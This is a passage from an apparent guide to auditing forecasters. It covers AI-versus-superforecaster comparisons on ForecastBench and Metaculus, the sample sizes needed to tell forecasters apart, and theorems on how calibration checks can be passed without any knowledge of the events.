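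Metaculus scores the bots against the professionals by comparing the probabilities each team gave to the outcome that occurred. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.0, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026, and Wilson reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, which corresponds to more than 99% of the professionals' probability.

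### When forecasters answered different questions

ForecastBench can't directly compare today's AI systems with its superforecasters. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones every two weeks. The two groups have no questions in common, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for question difficulty.

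ForecastBench uses the market's own squared error to measure the difficulty of market questions, which are those taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score of 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and another has a score of 0.14 on questions where the market scored 0.15. The first forecaster's score is much better, but it is 0.01 worse than the market's, while the second's is 0.01 better. The second forecaster therefore ranks higher after adjusting for difficulty.

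The other half of the questions, called dataset questions, come from public statistics and have no market price. For these, ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every forecaster together, using forecasters who answered both old and new questions as links. If a 2024 model did 0.03 worse than the superforecasters on the old questions, and a new system does 0.04 better than that model on later ones, the new system comes out 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters. (The real calculation uses many such links at once.)

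This only works if the linking model forecasts equally well throughout. A model with no access to news gets worse as its training data ages, which would make newer systems look too good. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after that model's training cutoff.

The market adjustment also assumes that prices were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If AI traders have since made prices more accurate, today's systems face a tougher baseline than the superforecasters did. Dominus also found that on questions where the market's error was larger, other forecasters' errors rose by only about two thirds as much as the market's. Subtracting the market's whole error therefore favours anyone who answered many hard questions, though this made almost no difference for the superforecasters' mix of questions.

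Adjusting scores is still much better than comparing raw ones. According to Dominus, in the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for rankings based on raw scores.

### The claim that AI had caught up

When ForecastBench began, superforecasters beat the best language model on 200 questions by a margin far larger than luck would explain (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025).

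On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. It reported a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by luck about 41% of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These results gave no strong reason to think the AI systems were worse, though a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The superforecasters were still in the top row of a table the institute posted that day, which de Neufville reproduces.

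The institute also reported that Cassi's system was the first named AI system to overtake the superforecasters on market questions. It gave this result special weight because market questions often need judgment about unusual events, whereas an AI can answer many dataset questions by looking up figures and calculating base rates.

In the same post, the institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, that its statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time, and that results could change as more questions were settled. The scores' uncertainty ranges also overlapped so much that the evidence fitted parity better than an AI lead.

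Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied eight days later. It objected that the institute was comparing systems that keep improving with one set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better. In April, Good Judgment had estimated that about eight people answered each question, while even its basic commissions use at least 16.

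The superforecasters and the AI systems are hard to compare because they answered no questions in common. The age of the human forecasts isn't unfair in itself, because both groups answered before anyone knew the outcomes. The point about teamwork is stronger for a client choosing between an AI system and a team from Good Judgment, because ForecastBench never tested such a team. Good Judgment says AI hasn't matched its forecasters in client work, but admits the sample is small.

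Good Judgment also questioned whether market questions test judgment. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster could use sports data for the first and climate data for the second, so the two kinds of question are not clearly distinct.

One of its arguments, now outdated, cited Metaculus's reports that professionals had led the AI systems in every contest "by a large margin". That was a fair description of the contests up to mid-2025, but in both 2026 contests the margin was small enough that luck could explain it.

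Good Judgment's most serious objection was that leading systems might be copying market prices. Bastani and colleagues themselves reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement didn't mention this. It also cited a *Financial Times* test in which an AI matched but didn't beat the market on interest rates.

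### Did anyone beat the price?

In August, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus asked whether any entry had done better than the market. ForecastBench gives entrants in its main contest a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. It also gave the superforecasters a market price, so both groups had any advantage that came from seeing one. One superforecaster wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

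Dominus tested 527 entries that had at least 50 settled market questions. It repeatedly drew random samples of each entry's questions to see how much the entry's average result depended on which questions it had answered. The market beat 442 of the entries by more than luck would explain. No entry beat the market after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

Two came close to passing: Cassi's system, which improved on the market's Brier score by 0.022, and the superforecasters, who did so by 0.017. Each would have passed if it had been the only one tested. Dominus judges these two without the correction because other people had already singled them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who had been the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute named because it had come top on much the same data.

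Dominus describes the test as a comparison with the price that entrants had seen, but the test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which subtract the error of the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer and more accurate. Against the older price, fewer than 442 entries might have lost, and the top two would have won by more.

Dominus also calculated the Brier Index that a forecaster would get on market questions by copying the price every time:

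| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants saw | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models did little better than always saying 50% until they were shown the market price. Their scores then became respectable, but they would have done better still by submitting the price unchanged. Copying the older price would have matched or beaten 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. An index of 68 on these questions is therefore no evidence that a system can forecast without seeing a market price.

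The superforecasters' skill is easier to see on their 57 settled market questions. Their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their skill score against the market was 17%. But 57 questions is a small sample for such an important comparison. Those questions count for half of the superforecasters' overall result on ForecastBench, as much as their 521 dataset questions.

Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much a model's forecast improves a prediction that already uses the market price. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading general models improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 on average, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09, but that figure comes from the only round with human forecasts. Outside systems that did their own research seemed to add slightly more than the general models,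 though Vaticinus calls this signal fragile. The small average improvement is therefore better evidence about plain language models than about systems like Cassi's.

Cassi openly uses market prices. Bastani and colleagues explained in early 2026 that its system compares its own forecast with the market's and, if they differ a lot, has a language model review the forecast and perhaps change it. This improved its Brier score by almost 0.01. The step is a sensible way to get accurate answers, and it benefits clients whose questions have market prices. For questions that nobody trades, clients need to know how well the system does without it.

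An auditor can get some idea of whether a forecaster is copying the market by comparing each forecast with the market price and looking at those that differ by at least 10 percentage points. Where the two agree, they get almost the same score, so nearly all of any advantage over the market must come from the disagreements. If there are very few, the record is little evidence of the forecaster's own judgment. Having few disagreements doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters often reach similar probabilities independently. A trial on questions without a market is a better test.

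Dominus credits the institute with disclosing all of these effects first, and objects mainly to how other people repeat its figures without the caveats.

### A score that fell without a new forecast

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points between April 2026, when Good Judgment quoted it, and August, even though they made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the last step of the calculation.

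After subtracting the market's error on each question, ForecastBench adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of settled questions. This makes the result look like an ordinary Brier score, which ForecastBench then converts to the index. As new questions settled, the pool became harder and the market's average error rose by 37%:

| | 9 April | 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
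| Market's average error over the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted Brier score | 0.039 | 0.060 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Market's Brier Index | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' advantage over the market didn't change, but it shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3 on the index because the index uses a square root.

The change in the pool can't explain why Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters, because on any given day ForecastBench adds the same amount to everyone's score. Good Judgment's April figures were correct when it published them, but a reader who compared the superforecasters' 80.3 from April with Cassi's 76.6 from August would wrongly conclude that the humans were still ahead. An auditor should take both scores from the leaderboard on the same day, or use the score relative to the market, which doesn't depend on the rest of the pool.

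### The promised new round

The Forecasting Research Institute said in July that it would collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026. A search in early December found no published results. Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, was still citing the July announcement on 19 November.

New forecasts would let the institute compare humans and current AI systems on the same questions, which would answer the strongest criticism of its claim. Good Judgment expects that repeating the old design would only "reset the clock". It instead wants a continuing contest in which forecasters update their answers and real decision makers suggest the questions. That would be closer to what clients buy, but Good Judgment would probably also do better in it.

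Until the institute publishes a new round, Metaculus's contests are better evidence of how people and AI compare on identical questions. They also suggest that the two are close, but their questions settle within months, so they can't show who forecasts better several years ahead.

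## How many settled forecasts an auditor needs

About 30 settled forecasts are usually enough to show that a forecaster like C is overconfident. Showing that B has a better Brier score than C takes about 160, and telling two good forecasters apart can take thousands. These comparisons need many forecasts because luck, which statisticians call sampling error, affects every record, and its effect shrinks slowly as the record grows.

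### One outcome

In its reply to the claim that AI had caught up, Good Judgment says superforecasters kept their forecast of a rate cut at 100% before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025. The market's forecast was in the low 90s, and that of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90% before moving back towards the others.

If the market's probability of a cut was 92%, the cut shifts the odds towards the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (1 divided by 0.92). It would take 36 outcomes like this in a row to bring the odds to about 20 to 1, or four and a half years, since the Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year. Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. That would be much better evidence, but its reply doesn't include scores for the whole series.

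An unexpected outcome is more informative. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists the chances that four forecasters gave Hillary Clinton on the morning of the vote: 72% from FiveThirtyEight, 91% from the *New York Times*, 98% from the *Huffington Post* and 99% from the Princeton Election Consortium. Clinton's loss favours FiveThirtyEight over Princeton by 28 to 1, because FiveThirtyEight had given it a 28% chance and Princeton 1%. It doesn't show that 72% was right, since a forecast of 50% would have scored better than all four.

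### One group of forecasts

Suppose that a forecaster gives 70% to 40 unrelated events and that 70% is exactly right. On average 28 will happen, but the number varies from one set of 40 to the next. The standard error measures how much the observed share typically varies:

Standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) = 0.072, or about 7 percentage points

If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 40 events a 70% chance, the share that happen will be within two standard errors of 70% about 95% of the time, or about 14 points either way. Anything from 22 to 34 events is within the range of ordinary luck. Halving that range takes four times as many forecasts, so the auditor would need 160 to narrow it to 7 points either way and 640 to narrow it to 3.5.

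Exactly 28 of the 40 events to which B gave a 70% chance happened, but this is weaker support for B than it looks. If such events really happened only 60% of the time, B would still get 28 or more out of 40 about one time in eight.

C's 95% group had 28 successes instead of about 38, which is far outside its range. If each of the 40 forecasts had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of 28 or fewer successes would be about 1 in 2.7 million, as calculated by the spreadsheet formula =BINOM.DIST(28,40,0.95,TRUE).

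C's overconfidence would show up in a much shorter record, because C is 95% sure of every answer and the auditor can treat all its forecasts as one group. On 30 questions, a forecaster that is right 95% of the time would miss 1.5 on average and would have less than a 2% chance of missing five or more. C misses 24% of its questions, so its chance of missing five or more would be nearly 90%.

An auditor who checks many groups of forecasts should expect occasional false alarms. If a reliability diagram has ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 40% chance of at least one group falling outside its 95% range.

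### Two forecasters on the same questions

To compare B with C, the auditor subtracts B's squared error from C's on each question. With B's probabilities in column E, the outcomes in F and C's probabilities in G, the formula is =(G2-F2)^2-(E2-F2)^2. A positive number means B did better on that question.

The average gap is 0.0385, but the individual gaps vary widely. B loses 0.0375 or 0.0875 on each of the 76 questions where both forecasters leaned the right way, and gains 0.2625 or 0.4125 on each of the other 24. The standard deviation, which measures this spread, is about 0.173 (the STDEV.S function calculates it). Dividing it by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error of the average gap. If B really is better by 0.0385, this is what an auditor can expect:

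| Settled questions | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Chance that C looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.035 | 1.1 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.017 | 2.2 | 1% |
| 160 | 0.014 | 2.8 | Under 1% |

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time. The invented record passes with 2.2. But the observed gap would be different in another 100 questions, and only about 60% of such records would pass. For an 80% chance of passing, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors. This gives a general formula:

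Questions needed = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the gaps ÷ true gap)²

The 7.85 is about 2.8 squared. For B and C, the auditor needs about 160 settled forecasts. The auditor doesn't know the true gap in advance, so it makes sense to use the smallest gap that would change the client's decision.

*Foresight Arena* makes a similar calculation for an AI competing with a market price. It assumes that the two typically differ by 15 percentage points on even-odds events, which makes the standard deviation 0.15. It also tests only whether the AI is better, not whether it is worse, which lowers the multiplier to about 6.2. Its formula therefore asks for fewer questions:

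| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed, with B and C's standard deviation | Questions needed, by *Foresight Arena*'s formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 56 |
| 0.0385 | 160 | 94 |
| 0.02 | 590 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 2,360 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 9,430 | 5,567 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The superforecasters' lead of 0.017 over the market on ForecastBench came from 57 questions, but by the formula in *Foresight Arena*, detecting a lead of that size takes about 480.

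These figures are only a guide, because the standard deviation depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. *Foresight Arena* shows that on a single question it equals twice the difference between the forecasts, multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the event's true chance. If an AI copies the market, both the difference and the standard deviation are zero, and no number of questions will reveal anything about its skill. If an AI correctly forecasts 50% on every question while the market is off by 10 percentage points, its advantage is 0.01, and about 620 questions would be enough to detect it instead of 1,392. An auditor who already has some data should use the standard deviation from the actual record.

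The calculation also assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions. If B and C had answered separate sets of similar questions, one set might have had more surprising outcomes than the other, so luck would affect the comparison more. The auditor would then need about 1,040 questions for each forecaster, instead of 160 shared questions.

A statistically significant gap in a short record is also probably exaggerated. After 25 questions, the measured gap between B and C would have to reach 0.068, almost twice its true size, to count as significant. A seller who runs several small trials and publishes only the significant one will overstate the product's advantage, even if it is real.

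### When questions are related

All of these numbers assume that the questions are independent, so that one outcome gives no hint about another. Forecasts about politics and markets often break this rule. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the two on 16 US Senate races the day before the vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. (Alaska was still too close to call, and these scores assume that the Democrat won there. With a Republican win they would be 0.108 and 0.130.)

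Iowa, Ohio, Michigan, Kansas and South Carolina account for nearly all of the superforecasters' lead in the first pair of scores. In all five races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. They may have understood each state better, but a single nationwide shift towards the Democrats would have produced the same five successes, so the lead could be closer to evidence of one good call than of five.

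Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for how much related results add. Rearranged for a single election, it gives the number of independent questions that a set of related ones is worth:

Effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of questions, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results on any two of them, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always match. If the correlation among the Senate races were 0.2, the 16 races would be worth four independent questions. Adding more races would never raise that number above five (1 divided by 0.2). Even with a correlation of only 0.05, 100 questions would be worth about 17 independent ones.

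An auditor rarely knows how correlated the questions are, but can group them by the event they depend on, average the gaps within each group, and treat each average as one result. Thirty questions that depend on the same election then count as one result. This may be too strict if the questions are only loosely connected, but it is safer than counting all 30 separately.

Comparisons that look decisive need the same caution. In *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), Wilson reports that Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. Both bots in a pair used the same model, one with a standard reasoning setting and the other with a higher one. The bot with the higher setting won in all eight pairs. The chance of getting eight heads in eight coin tosses is 1 in 256, but Wilson points out that the eight wins aren't fully independent because every pair answered the same questions.

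### Events that happen every four years

Some subjects will never provide enough questions. Grimmer and colleagues compared an imaginary forecaster who calls 75% of presidential elections correctly with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind, and a 50% chance of being level. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 85% of the time needs 48 years, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 2,236 years.

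Telling good forecasters apart is even harder. In another calculation, one candidate always has an 89% chance of winning. To have a 95% chance of a better Brier score, a forecaster who always says 89% needs 28 years against someone who says 50%, but 2,588 years against someone who says 85%. Results from individual states help less than their number suggests, because polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. In simulations that used state results, it still took 84 years to distinguish a perfect forecaster from *The Economist*'s 2020 model by Brier score.

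The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, thinks the first of these claims goes too far. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he objects that Grimmer and colleagues compare the forecaster with the coin-tosser only on who won. Forecasters also predict the margin, and elections such as 1984 and 1996 were never toss-ups. Predicting a landslide's margin to within a few points is much stronger evidence of skill than naming the winner. Grimmer and colleagues reply, in a response Gelman prints, that such forecasts look reasonable in hindsight but that distinguishing them from other plausible forecasts takes more data.

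Gelman's objection seems right for the comparison with a coin. It also suggests that a client could ask an AI forecaster for the chance that a candidate will win by more than two, five and ten points, as well as the chance of winning at all. The answers are closely related, so they don't count as four separate elections, but checking all four tells an auditor more than checking only the forecast of who wins.

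Both sides agree that it is hard to choose between reasonable election forecasts on their accuracy alone. Gelman accepts that past results can rule out some very bad forecasts, such as a 99% chance of a Clinton win, but says that choosing between reasonable ones this way is essentially impossible. A client who wants an AI for presidential elections will have to rely partly on its record on other questions. Grimmer and colleagues warn that that record is unlikely to help much, because models that do well on sport or congressional races don't necessarily do well on presidential ones.

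### "No significant difference" does not mean "equal"

When the gap between forecasters' scores is not statistically significant, the forecasters may be equally good, or the record may be too short to show which is better. Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals illustrate both possibilities. The scores below come from Wilson, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column shows the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well (the 95% confidence interval). The last range in that column is estimated from the published p-value.

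| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Range that fits the data |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

In the fourth quarter of 2024 the range included zero, so the professionals' lead was not statistically significant. The bots had not caught up, however, and lost the next two contests by about twice that margin. The previous quarter's lead had been significant, but both results were close to the threshold and only 2.4 points apart, a difference that luck could easily explain.

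In summer 2026 the professionals led by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. This means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large by luck 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. The data would also fit a true lead of six points for either side, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 6% more probability than the other team did.

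The two 2026 results are still much better evidence of near-equality than the one from late 2024, because their ranges are narrower and exclude the large deficits of 2025. Averaging the two 2026 results, with more weight on the more precise spring one, gives a score of about −1.0 and a range from −4.1 to 2.1. The bots changed between seasons, so this average describes the year's best bots, not a particular team. Detecting a true lead as small as the 1.25 points in spring would take about 1,660 questions, or nearly 17 contests of 99 questions each.

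Astral Codex Ten discusses a Metaculus Cup of about fifty questions in which humans came first and second and an AI came third. According to the post, luck plays a large part in any such contest, so humans and AIs are realistically in a "statistical dead heat". Luck is a good reason to distrust the ranking, but it doesn't show that humans and AIs forecast equally well. The 2026 contests with professionals are better evidence of a dead heat than the Cup is.

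Rankings of individuals need even more caution, because they leave more room for luck to affect someone's place. In spring 2026, the top ten bots had average scores from 13.2 to 18.9, but the uncertainty range around each score was about 8.5 points wide, so Metaculus could not clearly rank any of them above another. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

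*Foresight Arena* shows this more clearly because its simulation fixes in advance which forecasters have skill. Three simulated forecasters drew on the true probabilities, while two others only followed the market price with some added error. After about 350 forecasts each, the first three had beaten the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant. A report of "no significant difference from the market" would have been accurate for all three, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude that they had no skill. A forecaster that picked its probabilities at random was easy to detect, scoring more than seven standard errors worse than the market.

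To show that two forecasters are close enough to treat as equal, the auditor must first decide how large a gap would matter. Suppose a client would pay extra for any forecaster whose Brier score is better by at least 0.02. The auditor calculates the range two standard errors either side of the observed gap and checks whether all of it lies between −0.02 and 0.02. If it does, the client can buy the cheaper product. If the range includes both zero and 0.02, the record is too short to tell whether the gap matters.

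### Whether skill lasts

Counting settled forecasts is worthwhile only if forecasters who did well in the past tend to do well later. This seems to be true of human forecasters. In a 2018 tournament run by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, researchers followed 326 volunteers who could choose among 188 geopolitical questions. Those who were more accurate on the first half of the questions tended to be more accurate on the second half.

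The researchers also found that after only 20 settled questions, volunteers' activity and past accuracy together predicted their later accuracy better than intelligence tests and other personal measures did. The best single predictor was the number of forecasts a person had made, including updates, until about 40 questions had settled; after that, it was past accuracy. After 80 questions, a model combining past accuracy with the other information explained 57% of the differences in skill if it adjusted for the difficulty and timing of the questions, and 34% if it used a simpler average.

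There is some evidence that skill lasts among bots too, at least within a season. In summer 2026, Metaculus's team of the ten best bots, chosen by their scores on separate questions, almost matched the professionals, while the team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind. If the ten had been chosen only because they were lucky, they should have done no better than the rest. A team of ten bots chosen at random would have been a fairer comparison, since a team's size also affects its score.

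A person can build up a forecasting record over years, but an AI forecaster may not stay the same for long enough. Metaculus runs about three tournaments a year, and its spring tournament had 297 scored questions, enough to detect a gap like the one between B and C. Detecting a gap of 0.01 with the same spread would take about eight tournaments, or more than two and a half years, and few builders will keep the same model that long.

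## How a poor forecaster can pass a calibration check

A longer record reduces the effect of luck, but good calibration still doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the events. Forecaster A, for example, was perfectly calibrated without separating likely events from unlikely ones.

Poor calibration is much more informative than good calibration. *Calibration*, a 2011 survey by Foster and Vohra, quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain gaps that large. But these pundits weren't trying to pass a calibration check, and a forecaster who is trying can pass one without knowing anything about the events.

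### Passing without any knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can always make the forecasts miscalibrated by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The paper proves that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can eventually bring the stated probabilities as close to the observed frequencies as they like, whatever the weather does. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear in print.

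Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simpler method, which uses nothing except the forecaster's own record:

1. Use only a few probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each probability, subtract the number of rainy days there should have been from the number there were. If the forecaster has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 10 of them, the gap is +2, because there should have been 8.
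3. If any probability has a gap of zero, forecast that.
4. Otherwise, find two neighbouring probabilities where the lower one has had too much rain and the higher one too little. Choose between them at random, favouring the one with the smaller gap.

Such a pair always exists. It can't have rained less often than forecast on the 0% days or more often than forecast on the 100% days, so the gaps must change direction somewhere in between.

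Suppose the forecaster has also said 50% on 20 days and it rained on 8 of them, a gap of −2. The two gaps are equally large, so the forecaster tosses a coin:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Coin picks 40% (gap +2) | Gap widens to +2.6 | Gap narrows to +1.6 |
| Coin picks 50% (gap −2) | Gap narrows to −1.5 | Gap widens to −2.5 |

The coin is as likely to narrow a gap as to widen one, whatever the weather, so the gaps stay small compared with the length of the record. How small they stay depends on how closely spaced the allowed probabilities are. A gap of 2 is large in a group of 20 forecasts but trivial in a group of 2,000. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" instead of forecasting, because the forecaster corrects its past averages without predicting anything about tomorrow.

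### How far this applies to real records

The method works only if the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast, the opponent doesn't know how the coin landed, and the auditor groups the forecasts only by their stated probability.

An ignorant forecaster may also need a long record to pass. Hart proved that 1,000 forecasts are enough to guarantee an average gap of at most 10 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency, and that 125 are enough for 20 points. Forecaster C's average gap was 19 points, so a guarantee of 20 is weak. But these figures assume an opponent who is trying to ruin the record. Ordinary events have no such opponent behind them, so an ignorant forecaster would often do better.

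Many AI forecasters couldn't use the method as it stands, because they make many forecasts before learning any outcomes. ForecastBench's entrants submit up to 500 forecasts in a day and wait at least two weeks for the first outcomes. In the invented record, all three forecasters answered all 100 questions before any had settled. The method would suit a series of questions that settle quickly, such as a daily question about whether a share price will rise.

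An ignorant forecaster rarely needs such an elaborate method. It can be well calibrated by always giving the base rate, as A does, or by copying market prices. The theorem matters to an auditor mainly because it limits what good calibration can prove, even over a very long record.

### Seidenfeld's objection

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that when a record is short, a calibration score gives forecasters a reason to hide what they believe. They can improve their expected score by ignoring what they know about particular questions and stating the frequency for a larger group of questions, which is easier to predict.

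The same incentive applies to B. Suppose its probabilities of 20% and 70% are exactly right. Luck will still move the observed frequencies a little, so over 100 questions its calibration error will average about 0.0037. If B said 40% every time, the average would fall to 0.0018, because luck has less effect on one large group than on two smaller ones. But its expected Brier score would worsen from 0.180 to 0.240. A bonus for good calibration would therefore reward B for discarding information, while a bonus based on the Brier score would reward it for reporting its actual probabilities.

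Seidenfeld also thought that long-run calibration should not be used to choose between forecasters. Anyone who gets regular feedback and whose probabilities don't contradict each other must expect to be well calibrated eventually, so two forecasters who disagree about everything can both be sure of passing.

Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart give the example of a traveller who arrives in a new city and hears the chance of rain. If the forecast is calibrated, the traveller can decide whether to unpack an umbrella without first learning how the local forecaster exaggerates.

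### Harder tests of one forecaster

An auditor could look for patterns that a simple calibration check misses. Foster and Vohra's survey describes weather that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. But it always rains on the day after two dry ones, so checking only those days would expose the forecaster's ignorance.

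In theory, adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. The survey describes a proof that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass every check on a list, even an infinitely long one. Scoring calibration differently doesn't help either, because forecasts calibrated by the usual squared measure are also calibrated under every proper scoring rule whose penalties have an upper limit, as Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating*.

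In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a much broader result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If such a test is very likely to pass someone who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can pass it with the same high probability, whatever the outcomes are.

The proof first supposes that the forecaster knows the opponent's strategy. It could then work out the true probabilities and pass by stating them, so every strategy has a winning reply. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that one randomised strategy works against all of them. Normally it would be a mistake to infer this, just as, in Hart's example, every child has a mother but there is no mother of all children. The inference is valid in games like this one because the players can randomise.

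Researchers have found exceptions, but these offer an auditor little practical help. Olszewski and Sandroni's *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) constructs a test that ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. However, their *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (2008) shows that such tests must use predictions that depend on data not yet available, but a record normally contains only the forecasts the system actually made. An ignorant forecaster can also put off failing any test for any number of periods chosen in advance, according to their *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008).

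These proofs assume that the forecaster has unlimited computing power. Foster and Vohra describe a quick test, designed by Vohra and Lance Fortnow, that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by finding the factors of large numbers. Many encryption systems rely on this being impractical. A real forecaster may therefore be unable to carry out the strategy that the theorem shows to exist.

### Comparing rival forecasters

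These results all concern a single forecaster, and ignorance is much easier to detect when there is a second forecaster to compare. In *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, Feinberg and Stewart (2008) propose a "cross-calibration" test, which groups questions by what both forecasters said. If one repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment when the other gives 30%, the share of those cases in which unemployment rises can't match both forecasts.

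A passes an ordinary calibration check on the invented record. But on the 60 questions where A forecast 40% and B forecast 20%, 20% of the events happened, so A fails the cross-calibration test and B passes. With A's forecasts in column E, the outcomes in F and B's forecasts in G, =AVERAGEIFS(F:F,E:E,0.4,G:G,0.2) calculates the share of events that happened in this group.

Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass in the long run, whatever its rivals do. If such a forecaster takes part, an ignorant one will fail in all but a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense.

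*Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a test that takes a fixed number of forecasts and compares how likely each forecaster's probabilities made the actual outcomes. The 100 outcomes in the invented record were about 380,000 times as likely under B's probabilities as under A's, although both have a calibration error of zero. If two forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, the test can't distinguish them, but the client then loses little by picking the wrong one.

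A comparison is less reliable if one forecaster knows how its rival makes forecasts. Foster and Vohra point out that the rival then becomes part of a known test, so the earlier results about a single forecaster apply. An auditor should therefore collect both sets of forecasts at the same time and keep each seller from seeing the other's.

Both proofs also assume that one of the forecasters knows the true probabilities, which nobody does for elections or mergers. The survey describes a 2009 result by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that if every forecaster is ignorant, they may all be able to pass a comparative test. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters will almost never both pass, but it also fails some forecasters who know the true probabilities. In practice, a comparison can show that B knows more than A, but not that B knows enough for the client's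 purposes.

### Four ways to flatter a calibration chart

A record can look well calibrated for much simpler reasons than the ones in these theorems. An auditor can check for four of them in a spreadsheet:

| Cause | Reading error that lets it through | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors cancel | Assuming that overall calibration holds for every subject | Split each group by subject |
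| Convenient groups | Treating the chart's groups as the only possible ones | Regroup the forecasts |
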